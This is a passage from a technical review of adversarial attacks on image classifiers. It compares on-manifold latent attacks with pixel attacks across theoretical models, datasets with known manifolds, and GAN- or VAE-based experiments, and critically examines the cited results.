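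Attacks that move only along the data manifold or only perpendicular to it can also miss errors that require both kinds of movement. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) divides adversarial risk into a part due to changes within the manifold and a part due to changes perpendicular to it, and proves upper and lower bounds on the total risk in terms of these parts. It also constructs a case in which both parts are zero but the total is not. This could happen if a classifier errs in a small region just off a part of the manifold that contains no data. An attack misses this region if it moves only along the manifold, or only perpendicular to the manifold from a data point, but a diagonal move reaches it.

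Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite practical conclusion to Xiao and colleagues, that defenders might improve robustness by working only on the perpendicular part. *Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, the journal extension of their paper, adds that this might avoid some of the usual trade-off with accuracy. This advice suits a defender whose attacker has a small pixel budget, but it doesn't address the moved edge, which lies on the manifold and far outside the pixel ball.

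### Attacks that keep the true label

None of these theories gives an exact account of a robustly trained classifier facing an attacker who must preserve the label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, provide one for linear classifiers. Let $w_*$ be the true weights, so that the probability of each class depends only on $\langle w_*, x\rangle$, and let $\hat w$ be the learned weights. A consistent attack changes the classifier's answer and leaves $\langle w_*, x\rangle$ exactly as it was. The attacker can therefore use only the part of $\hat w$ that differs in direction from $w_*$, and an attack within an L2 budget ε succeeds when

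$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2 \ge |\langle \hat w, x\rangle|$$

where $\hat w_\perp$ is the component of $\hat w$ perpendicular to $w_*$. For an L-infinity budget, the smallest value of $\|\hat w - \nu w_*\|_1$ over all numbers ν replaces $\|\hat w_\perp\|_2$. A classifier that points in exactly the right direction has no consistent adversarial examples, however small its margins.

If the labels contain no randomness, a consistent attack, which must keep the label unchanged, causes exactly as many errors with budget ε as an unrestricted attack with budget $\rho\varepsilon$. Under an L2 budget, ρ is the sine of the angle between the learned and the true weights. When the cosine of that angle is 0.9, for instance, ρ is 0.44, so having to keep the label has the same effect as cutting the attacker's budget by a little over half.

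In the Gaussian illustration, the condition rules out a consistent attack on the ordinary fit at any budget, because that fit points along the true weights. Robust fitting at $L = 1$ turns the weights by about 43°, which allows a consistent attack of length 1.25 from the mean to succeed. This attack moves almost exactly along the manifold. Adversarial training in this example removed errors where the perturbation changed the true label, but it introduced errors on perturbations that preserve the label.

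That outcome depends on starting from perfect knowledge of the data. A learner with a finite sample begins with misaligned weights, and robust training can then help or hurt. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that penalising the norm that matches the attack also caps the part of $\hat w$ a consistent attacker can use. But under their assumptions, even the best possible estimator keeps some misalignment at any finite sample size, with an error that falls in inverse proportion to the number of samples per dimension. Some consistent attacks therefore remain, except in problems where the true weights are sparse or take only a few possible values. In those problems, a large enough sample can reveal the weights exactly.

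The second half of their analysis models a latent-space attack. The true label depends on a latent vector $z$, but the classifier receives only $x = Fz + u$, where $F$ is a fixed matrix and $u$ is noise. After robust training on perturbations of $x$, the attacker perturbs $z$ while preserving the label. The attack's effect depends on the vector $F^\top\hat\theta$, where $\hat\theta$ denotes the learned weights. This vector is the classifier's gradient carried back into latent space, the linear version of $J^\top g$. Again, the attacker can use only the part of it that is not parallel to the true weights.

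Vilucchio and colleagues derive exact error rates for this case when the numbers of samples, features and latent dimensions all grow together. When the training radius and regularisation are tuned optimally, errors under consistent latent attacks fall as the amount of data increases. Adding observed features, and with them parameters, lowers the total error under consistent attack over the range they plot, but the share of points that the attack itself turns from right to wrong stays flat or rises slightly. Both trends reverse at extreme numbers of features. A trained two-layer ReLU network showed the same qualitative trends on the same kind of data.

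Of these theories, only this one gives exact results for a classifier robustly trained in the observed space and attacked in the latent space. Its main version leaves out the mismatch in size that the moved edge illustrates, because when there are at least as many features as latent dimensions, $F$ copies the latent coordinates into the observed vector and fills the remaining entries with zeros. A latent change therefore keeps its length in the observed space, which need not happen with a real generator. The theory also requires attacks to keep $\langle w_*, x\rangle$ exactly constant, which is stricter than keeping the most probable class the same, so the calculated error rates are lower bounds on the damage that label-preserving attacks can do.

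## Experiments on datasets whose manifold is known exactly

Most of the theories above concern simple classifiers on idealised data. Trained image classifiers are harder to study because a flaw in the generator may explain why a latent attack on a photograph succeeds. Using a dataset with a known manifold rules out this explanation.

Some of these datasets follow an explicit rule, such as a formula or a list of transformations. Others consist of images produced by a trained generator. These images lie exactly on the generator's manifold, but that manifold only approximates the manifold of real photographs, so results on these datasets strictly apply only to generated images.

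### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used a dataset of 500-number vectors instead of images. Points of one class lie on a sphere of radius 1, and points of the other class lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The class depends only on the length of the vector, so an attack that stays on the sphere cannot change the true label. The attack is a version of PGD whose projection rescales the point to its original length after each step.

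Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors in 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors on the spheres. The nearest error it found from a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. A cap covering 1% of a sphere in 500 dimensions begins only about 0.10 above the equator, so most points are near it. A cap is also the shape that keeps an error region of a given size as far as possible from a random point. If a classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the mean distance to its nearest error is therefore at most about

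$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $n = 500$ the limit is 0.10 at 99% accuracy and 0.23 at one error in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

A second network in the paper shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, even though well over half of the coefficients were outside that range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel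 out. An attacker can concentrate the length in a few directions where the coefficients are wrong. With unlimited training data, the network learned coefficients that were all within the range.

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the theorem carries over to images. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical error region that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from an image. For a real network with 0.7% test error, the mean distance to an error was only 1.3. A classifier on MNIST could therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate. The theorem rules this out for a network already at the limit on the spheres. None of the sphere networks had undergone adversarial training.

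### Printed letters under known transformations

Stutz and colleagues applied the idea to images with FONTS, their dataset of randomly transformed printed letters. It contains the letters A to J from 1,000 Google fonts, with 112 versions of each letter in each font. The images are 28 × 28 pixels, with 960,000 for training and 40,000 for testing. Six numbers describe each transformation: two for shift, two for shear, and one each for scale and rotation. The program that applies the transformation is differentiable, so it can serve as the generator $G$, with the six numbers as the latent code.

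The latent budget was η = 0.3. In the paper's units for the transformations, this allows a rotation of only about 17° but a shift of three quarters of the full range, so the attacked letter can sit in a visibly different place. In rare cases it can also look like another letter; for example, an H on its side resembles an I with serifs.

Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks at each training-set size, to vary how well the classifiers generalised. They attacked each network through both the transformation and the pixels. The pixel budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

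Both test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell as the training set grew. The success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The same patterns appeared with fully connected networks and with versions of ResNet and VGG. These patterns were weaker for transfer attacks, which succeeded far less often.

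On FONTS, adversarially trained networks needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normally trained ones to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the noise patterns that adversarially trained networks have to learn in addition to the letters.

### How far pixel attacks leave the manifold

When the manifold is known, researchers can also measure how far an ordinary adversarial example is from it. For each adversarial letter, Stutz and colleagues searched for the transformation of the same letter and font closest to it. The search almost always returned the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. This suggests that the attack left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

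Their theoretical explanation is that a well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero everywhere on the nearby manifold. If the loss doesn't change along the manifold, its gradient has no component in that direction, so a gradient attack must start by moving perpendicular to the manifold.

The measurement supports the claim that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but it is weaker evidence about the angle at which they leave. If a fraction $f$ of the perturbation's length lies along a flat manifold, the distance to the manifold is $\sqrt{1-f^2}$ times the perturbation's length. For $f = 0.31$ the distance is still 95% of that length, which would be hard to distinguish from the 100% expected at a right angle. Random noise would also give a distance close to its full length, because a six-dimensional tangent space contains on average only about 9% of the length of a random vector in 784 dimensions.

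Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured what fraction of the gradient of a classifier's score lies in the tangent space of the data manifold. They generated a version of MNIST from a VAE with ten latent dimensions, so the decoder gives the exact tangent space at every image. The average fraction was 0.31 for a normally trained network and 0.68 for one adversarially trained against L2 attacks, compared with about 0.10 for a random vector.

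At $f = 0.68$, the distance to the manifold is only 73% of the perturbation's length. A small attack along the gradient of this robust network would still leave the manifold, but much of the movement would be along the manifold. This fits the Gaussian model above, in which robust training turned the gradient towards the manifold. The finding that pixel attacks leave the manifold at nearly a right angle therefore holds best for normally trained networks. It is not guaranteed even for those. Bordt and colleagues also construct a problem in which a classifier with no test errors has gradients along the manifold at about half the points and perpendicular to it at the rest.

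When a larger share of a classifier's gradient lies along the manifold, the classifier may have become more sensitive in those directions or only less sensitive in others. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separated the two possibilities on CIFAR-10, although they had to estimate the tangent space with an autoencoder. They added random noise of a fixed size either along the manifold or perpendicular to it and measured how much the classifier's output changed. As they increased the strength of robust training, sensitivity to perpendicular noise fell steadily. Sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same at first and fell only at high strengths, where accuracy also dropped steeply.

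That pattern matches the dimpled model's prediction that adversarial training leaves the distance to an error along the manifold roughly unchanged. This support is indirect because random noise is much weaker than an attack, and a network can respond little to random movements and still be vulnerable in a few directions.

### Is on-manifold robustness just generalization?

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". By their definition, an on-manifold adversarial example is a classification error on an image that the test set happened not to include. A classifier that generalises better makes fewer such errors, as the results on FONTS show.

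This is true of each example, but unlike test error, attack success depends on where errors are as well as how common they are.

Suppose the latent codes are spread evenly over a six-dimensional cube with sides of 1, and the classifier is wrong on exactly the codes in a smaller cube with sides of 0.3. The test error is $0.3^6$, or 0.07%. If the small cube is in the centre, an attacker who can change each entry by 0.3 can reach it from a region with sides of 0.9, which contains $0.9^6$, or 53%, of the codes. If it is in a corner, that region has sides of only 0.6 and contains 4.7% of the codes. The attack succeeds more than ten times as often in the first case, although the test error is the same in both.

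The spheres are an extreme case of the same effect, since the network made no observed test errors but still had an error close to a typical point. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, found another extreme case on data that even a decision tree can classify. Every coordinate lies between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Until the training set became very large, networks with over 99% accuracy still misclassified points that were close to almost every test point and within the correct class's range. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount of data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions, 10 million training points were not enough.

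In their most informative comparison, Madan and colleagues took a network trained on 20-dimensional data that had turned out robust and changed one part of its training at a time. Starting from correctly classified points, the attack succeeded for 8% of them when the training set was redrawn and for 99% when the initial weights were changed. Test accuracy could not have revealed this difference, because they attacked only networks with near-perfect accuracy.

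They also made a more realistic dataset by rendering 3D models of objects in 11 categories with random camera positions and lighting. Because the renderer is known, every image the attack finds could have appeared in the training data. Changing the camera parameters caused a ResNet18 to misclassify 71% of the images it had classified correctly, with an average change of 1.83% of the parameters' range. Changing the lighting did so for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%.

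Here, as on FONTS, the more accurate networks were also more robust. The four convolutional networks classified 75% to 82% of unaltered images correctly, and the camera attack succeeded on 45% to 71%. The three transformers classified 58% to 64% correctly, and the attack succeeded on 85% or 86%. All of these networks made many ordinary errors, so it is less surprising that an attacker found one near so many images. The earlier examples show, however, that high accuracy alone doesn't guarantee robustness.

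### Handwriting, clothing and faces

Stutz and colleagues repeated their tests on three datasets whose manifolds they could only approximate: EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA (faces, which the networks labelled as male or female). For these datasets, the attack searched the latent codes of class-specific VAE-GANs.

On EMNIST the attack made sensible changes, such as removing the tail of an 8, and its success rate closely followed test error. On Fashion-MNIST it might remove the collar of a pullover, but its success rate followed test error less closely. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the generated images were not close enough to the classifier's real errors. On CelebA most of the attacked faces did not look realistic, but the attack's success rate still fell with test error.

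On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each image with the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours, and the pixel attacks again appeared to leave the manifold almost perpendicularly. They leave it because some background pixels are black in every image, so an attack that lightens them produces an image that the dataset could not contain.

The results on CelebA weaken the argument about generalization. If unrealistic faces produce the same correlation, it is not evidence that the attack finds errors on the true manifold. The same problem arises when one VAE-GAN covers all classes. Stutz and colleagues reduced η to 0.1 in that test, but some attacks still changed the true class, and the success rate still followed test error. A classifier trained on more data may simply make fewer errors on many kinds of unusual images.

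### Adversarial training and generated CIFAR-10 images

The experiments so far provide little evidence about how adversarial training affects latent attacks. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) measured this effect on images from a GAN with 100 latent dimensions, trained on CIFAR-10. For each image, they looked for the smallest change that altered the classifier's prediction. They ran this search in three ways: allowing any pixel change, allowing only pixel changes that produced another image the GAN could generate, and measuring the size of the change in latent space.

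The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images change class, divided by the average length of an image or latent code. Both networks are Wide ResNets.

| Kind of change | Normal training | Adversarial training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pixel change | 0.00020 | 0.0020 | 10 times |
| Pixel change to another generated image | 0.0059 | 0.0083 | 1.4 times |
| Change to the latent code | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 1.2 times |

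Adversarial training made the network ten times harder to fool with arbitrary pixel changes but only slightly harder to fool with changes along the generator's surface. The nearest error was still off the surface. Before adversarial training, the nearest error on the surface was about 30 times as far away as the nearest error overall, and afterwards it was about four times as far.

A theorem in the same paper explains how the two kinds of robustness can come apart. Take any classifier $f$ and define a new one, $\tilde f$, that first replaces its input with the nearest generated image and then applies $f$. On generated images the two classifiers agree, so they make the same on-manifold errors. Now suppose that a pixel attack moves a generated image $x$ to $x'$ and changes the new classifier's answer. Let $x^*$ be the generated image nearest to $x'$. By the triangle inequality,

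$$\|x - x^*\| \le \|x - x'\| + \|x' - x^*\| \le 2\|x - x'\|$$

because $x'$ is at least as close to $x^*$ as to $x$. The classifier $f$ gives $x$ and $x^*$ different labels, so the pixel attack must cover at least half the distance to the nearest on-manifold change of class. A defender can thus make pixel attacks much harder without correcting a single error on the manifold.

Fawzi and colleagues count every change of prediction, including those where the true class changes too, so some of the closeness to class boundaries is unavoidable. They prove that for any classifier with ten equally common classes, even a perfect one, at least a quarter of the generated images lie within 0.016 of a class boundary in latent space, in the table's units. The adversarially trained network's figure is 0.0036, less than a quarter of that limit, so the limit does not explain most of its weakness.

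The images lie exactly on the generator's surface, but the classifiers were trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs, so some of the fragility could come from the difference between those photographs and the GAN's images.

### On-Manifold ImageNet

Lin and colleagues removed that mismatch by training and testing the classifiers on images from the same generator. They began with Mixed-10, a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes, and selected 69,480 images for training and another 7,200 for testing. They trained a StyleGAN on Mixed-10 at a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels and inverted it for each photograph $x$, using the combined distance described earlier:

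$$w = \arg\min_{w'} \; \mathrm{LPIPS}(G(w'), x) + \|G(w') - x\|_1$$

LPIPS, the perceptual term, compares how a neural network responds to the photograph and to its reconstruction $G(w)$, and the L1 term adds up the pixel differences between the two images. The reconstruction then replaces the photograph and keeps its label. The resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, has an exact latent code for every image.

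Lin and colleagues trained several networks with the standard ResNet-50 architecture on this dataset. Adversarial training used five PGD steps with a pixel budget of 4/255. They also tested TRADES, a variant whose loss combines the error on clean images with a penalty for any change in the prediction under attack. The tests used 50 steps of PGD with the same pixel budget and 50 steps of OM-PGD with η = 0.02.

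| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-50 | Under OM-PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Standard adversarial training | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| TRADES | 69.88% | 46.06% | 8.92% |

Standard adversarial training raised accuracy by almost 39 percentage points under the pixel attack but by only 7 under the latent attack. Of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, it still got about half right under PGD-50 and about one in ten under OM-PGD-50. TRADES added another 7 points of pixel robustness and less than 2 points of latent robustness. Networks trained directly against the latent attack do considerably better, so it is possible to resist the attack at this budget.

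Standard adversarial training slightly increases robustness to on-manifold attacks, from 19 test images with normal training to about 520 (7.23% of the test set). Lin and colleagues summarise this as no robustness. Some gain is to be expected because adversarial training produces smaller gradients.

These results also suggest that on-manifold robustness is more than generalization. Normal training gave the highest clean accuracy of the three methods and the lowest accuracy under the latent attack, and TRADES gave the reverse. In the experiment by Fawzi and colleagues, adversarial training likewise raised the error rate on clean images from 3.9% to 16.0% while slightly increasing the distance to a change of class in latent space. Changing the training method can therefore improve either accuracy or on-manifold robustness while reducing the other, although more training data can improve both.

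Many of the latent attacks also probably exceeded the pixel budget. The adversarially trained network classified at least 31.65% of the test images correctly under PGD-50 but not under OM-PGD-50. For each of these images, either the latent attack changed some pixel by more than 4/255, or PGD-50 missed an error within the budget. PGD-50 probably missed few such errors, because combining it with two other pixel attacks lowered accuracy only to 38.80%. Most of these failures therefore probably involve larger perturbations than adversarial training was designed to resist.

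### What limits the ImageNet result

The size of the gap depends on η, which Lin and colleagues chose. Their supplement varies the training budgets but gives no OM-PGD results at other test budgets. A smaller η would have made the adversarially trained network look better, and a larger one worse. Without a measurement of how much the latent changes alter the pixels, it is also unclear how strong an attack with η = 0.02 is.

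Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a human check of whether the attacked images still showed the original class. The latent codes cover all ten classes together, so some attacks may have changed the true label. If they did, the accuracy under OM-PGD-50 may understate how well the networks performed.

The manifold is also much less restrictive than the six transformations in FONTS. Lin and colleagues let the code differ from layer to layer of the StyleGAN, which makes photographs easier to reproduce. In the standard design at this resolution, the attacker can then adjust 7,168 numbers, compared with 196,608 pixel values. Many combinations of those numbers never occur when StyleGAN generates images in the usual way, so an attacked image can lie exactly on the manifold even if the generator would almost never produce it.

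At least 4,200 of the 7,200 images in the new test set must come from Mixed-10's original training set, on which the StyleGAN generator was trained, because the original test set had only 3,000 images. The classifiers were not trained on these images, so the overlap does not directly inflate their accuracy, but the generator may fit them better than it would fit new photographs.

The study covers one architecture and ten broad classes, and its networks were much less robust than the best ImageNet models described earlier. It does not establish whether the robustness of those models extends further along the manifold.

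Lin and colleagues tested whether their pixel results carried over to the original photographs. The adversarially trained network classified 71.08% of the photographs correctly without an attack and 37.32% under PGD-50, close to its results on the reconstructions. The normally trained network's clean accuracy fell from 74.72% on the reconstructions to 67.21% on the photographs, so it was more sensitive to the fine detail that the reconstructions had lost. They did not run the latent attack on the photographs, which has to start from a code and therefore from a reconstruction.

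## Attacks on real-image classifiers through GANs and VAEs

Outside these constructed datasets, a classifier trains on ordinary images and the attacker fits a generator to images of the same kind. An attack may then succeed because of a flaw in the generator, so it is important for people to check the images.

### Searching a GAN for digits and faces

The attack in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) starts from a random code instead of a photograph. It uses an auxiliary-classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator $G(z, y)$ takes a code $z$ and a class label $y$. A helper classifier $h$, trained alongside the generator, helps train it to produce images that match the label. Song, Shu and colleagues collected human votes on every image they counted as a success.

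Suppose the attacker wants the target classifier $f$ to read an image of class $s$ as class $t$. The attacker draws a random code $z^0$ with $m$ entries and then adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log f(t \mid G(z,s)) \;+\; \frac{w_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - r,\, 0\big) \;-\; w_2 \log h(s \mid G(z,s))$$

The first term falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second term penalises any entry of the code that moves more than $r$ from its starting value. Without this penalty, the search might keep returning the same image for each class. The third term falls as the helper classifier becomes more confident that the image still shows class $s$. Using the helper this way assumes that it and the target make different mistakes.

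The second term penalizes moves beyond the tolerance but does not forbid them, so the attack has no fixed budget η. Against an adversarially trained MNIST network, Song and colleagues set $r = 0.1$ and $w_1 = 50$. Raising the network's confidence in the wrong digit from 0.01% to 50% then lowers the first term by 8.5, enough to offset the penalty for moving every entry 0.17 beyond the tolerance. On MNIST they also set $w_2$ to zero, which removed the third term, so those searches did not use the helper classifier.

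Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then labelled each image as one of the classes or "N/A", and the majority vote became its label. On ordinary MNIST digits, this label matched the official one 99.6% of the time.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | PGD success | Latent attack success | Latent attack plus pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
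| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (faces, male or female) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The last column comes from a variant that also adds a small learned pattern to the pixels, up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets. The pattern makes little consistent difference.

The large gap between the PGD column and the latent columns is hard to interpret because they measure different things. The PGD success rate is the share of a fixed set of test images that the network misclassifies after the attack. The latent search restarts from a new random code whenever it fails, so every image shown to the workers had already fooled the network. The 85.2% is the share of those images in which the majority of workers saw the intended digit. The score would be the same whether the search fooled the network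 on every second attempt or every two-hundredth, provided the images were equally readable. Song and colleagues also caution that the PGD figures are not directly comparable, because PGD could aim for any wrong class and was limited to small changes.

The result does show that many such errors exist. The MNIST test produced 9,000 images, 100 for each pair of true and target digits. People read about 7,700 of them as the true digit, while the network classified them as the target digit. The CelebA figure is based on only 200 images, and the SVHN network was not very robust to begin with, since PGD attacks succeeded against it 59.9% of the time.

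The clarity of the images is harder to judge. All five workers agreed on roughly half of them, though the share varied by dataset. Song and colleagues report no votes on AC-GAN images generated without the search, so the disagreement may come from the search or from an imperfect generator.

Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to blame the classifier when it disagrees with the generator's label. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. For a random matrix with independent, bounded entries, they prove an upper bound on the average change per output, and this bound is lower when there are fewer inputs and more outputs. They infer that a small change to the code should alter the image less than it alters the classifier's answer. The votes are much better evidence than this argument, because trained networks do not have independent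 random weights, and a small average change to an image can still alter its class, as when a short stroke closes a 3 into an 8.

### What adversarial training changed

Song and colleagues did not run their attack on comparable undefended networks, so their main results cannot show whether adversarial training helped. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) later made that comparison in *AT-GAN*, running Song and colleagues' attack and their own on several small networks, with and without PGD-based adversarial training. Their method trains a copy of a trained GAN's generator to produce images that fool the target, with a penalty on the pixel distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image for the same code. The trained copy turns any random code into an attack image without a search, but these images need not lie on the surface that the original generator learned.

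The table shows success rates averaged over four networks each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and three for CelebA. Each arrow points from the rate under normal training to the rate under adversarial training.

| Dataset | PGD | Song and colleagues' attack | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% → 33% | 75% → 74% | 99% → 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% → 31% | 84% → 82% | 98% → 92% |
| CelebA | 95% → 11% | 96% → 87% | 98% → 99% |

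Adversarial training cut the average success of PGD by two thirds or more but barely changed that of the two GAN attacks. On MNIST, however, it made three of the four networks more vulnerable to the latent search and the fourth much less vulnerable.

These rates were measured without human votes, so they include images whose class may have changed. But they are the better measure of robustness in one respect, because without votes, a success rate below 100% for the latent search means that the rate includes failed searches.

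### Do the errors carry over to other networks?

Song and colleagues gave five other classifiers the MNIST images that had fooled the adversarially trained network but that people had read as intended. If these images were simply malformed, most classifiers should get them wrong.

| Classifier | Ordinary test digits | Latent attack images | Latent attack images with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
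| Same architecture, normal training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, normal training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| First certified network | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Second certified network | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

A network with the same architecture but ordinary training correctly classified 95.1% of the images, all of which the adversarially trained network had misclassified. This is good evidence that the digits were legible and that the errors were specific to the network under attack. The practical threat is also limited, because an attacker who cannot see the target's gradients would fool another adversarially trained network only about 6% of the time, unless the attack also added pixel noise.

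Song and colleagues trained the AC-GAN on every available image, including the test images, on the assumption that attackers can collect plenty of data. The classifiers saw only the training images, so the generator could draw on handwriting they had never seen. But unfamiliar handwriting alone is unlikely to account for the errors, because the attacks transferred weakly and the network classified 98.4% of the real test digits correctly.

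### Certified networks and visible changes

The two certified networks in the table come with a mathematical guarantee that, if a digit passes a test, changing its pixel values by at most 0.1 each cannot alter the network's answer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang built the first network, and Kolter and Wong built the second. The guarantees imply that an attack within this limit can fool the first on at most 35.0% of digits and the second on at most 5.8%.

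Song and colleagues made 1,000 images per digit against each network, this time counting any misclassification as a success. People read 86.6% and 88.8% of the images for the two networks as the intended digit. The rates were lowest for 1s, at 48.3% and 57.3%, possibly because a 1 has so little structure that changing it much makes it look like something else. Song and colleagues point out that the certificates remain valid, since they cover small changes to a given image and this attack makes new images.

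A pixel attack can succeed as often as the GAN attack if its budget is large enough. When Song and colleagues raised the PGD budget from 0.1 to 0.31 for the first network and to 0.2 for the second, PGD's success rates rose to 86.0% and 83.5%. They also paired attack images with unmodified digits and asked people to pick out the synthetic one. People identified the PGD images more often than the GAN images, 92.9% versus 76.8% of the time for the first network and 87.6% versus 78.2% for the second.

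Guessing would give 50%, so the GAN images were harder to spot than the PGD images, but people could still often identify them. If people guess whenever they can't tell, 76.8% means they recognised about 54% of the GAN images, compared with 86% of the PGD images. This comparison also lacks a baseline, because people may have been reacting to flaws in all of the AC-GAN's digits.

Better generators reduce this problem. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) edits the internal inputs of StyleGAN. Its style variables control features such as pose, furniture and colour, and its noise variables control fine random detail. Workers judged 74.7% of unedited StyleGAN images to be real photographs, compared with 70.8% of images with adversarial style changes and 74.3% of images with adversarial noise changes. The adversarial changes themselves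 therefore reduced realism only slightly. In a separate labelling test, the majority vote matched the intended class for about 99% of the attack images.

Poursaeed and colleagues made these images to fool an undefended network, then tested them on an ImageNet classifier with randomised smoothing. This defence classifies noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer, which is guaranteed not to change for input changes within an L2 radius. The classifier's accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% on the noise edits and 21.7% on the style edits. The study did not test a network adversarially trained on pixel changes, so it shows a similar gap only for a related defence.

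### Attacks through a VAE on MNIST and CIFAR

In the same paper as their Gaussian model, Xiao and colleagues tested normally and adversarially trained networks against the same latent attack. They ran OM-PGD through a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder both receive the class label. The latent codes have 10 entries for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Under pixel PGD | Under latent PGD |
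|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | Normal | 67.26% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 50.85% | 27.27% | 4.18% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the pixel attack by 92, 45 and 20 percentage points on the three datasets, but it raised accuracy under the latent attack by only about 4 or 5 points on each. Lin and colleagues found a very similar pattern on On-Manifold ImageNet.

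Xiao and colleagues also list ImageNet results, but their appendix attributes these to Lin and colleagues' experiment, so they are not a further replication. The figures match except in one cell, where Xiao and colleagues give 0.03% instead of the original 0.25%. This is probably a copying error, since 0.03% appears in the neighbouring row of the original table. The label "ImageNet" also makes the task sound harder than it was, because Lin and colleagues used reconstructed images in ten broad classes.

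The CIFAR results have a more serious weakness, because Xiao and colleagues give no accuracy for reconstructions with no attack applied. They acknowledge that their VAE models CIFAR-10 poorly and that perturbing the code blurs its output, which is why they kept the budget small. Some of the fall from 80.72% to 8.51% must come from the attack, but without that baseline we can't tell how much, if any, comes from the blur. There is reason to suspect the blur, since a single-step latent attack cut the normal network's accuracy to 7.07%, below the 15.08% left by a single-step pixel attack at the full budget of 8/255. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by training their classifiers on reconstructions as well.

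The evidence is clearer on MNIST, where a network that Xiao and colleagues trained on the latent attack classified 96.78% of such images correctly. The images must therefore still contain information about their class. People might still be unable to read them, because the decoder receives the label and might encode it in some subtle feature. The equivalent figure on CIFAR-10 was 26.66%, so it is possible that many of the images had become unreadable. Xiao and colleagues report no human check on either dataset.

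### Why attack rates do not compare across budgets

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold examples have "higher attack rates" than off-manifold ones. Their results for the normally trained MNIST network contradict this: the pixel attack reduced accuracy to 3.92%, and the latent attack reduced it to 10.74%. Even where the latent attack reduced accuracy more, the comparison is weak evidence of which kind of change is more dangerous.

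The success rate of either attack rises with its budget. A pixel budget of zero gives the ordinary error rate, and a large enough one lets the attacker replace the whole image. Which attack succeeds more often therefore depends on the choice of the budgets ε and η. In Song and colleagues' tests on certified networks, a larger pixel budget quickly narrowed the gap. The latent attack succeeded 88.8% of the time against the second network. No pixel attack can exceed 5.8% against that network at a budget of 0.1, but PGD reached 83.5% at a budget of 0.2.

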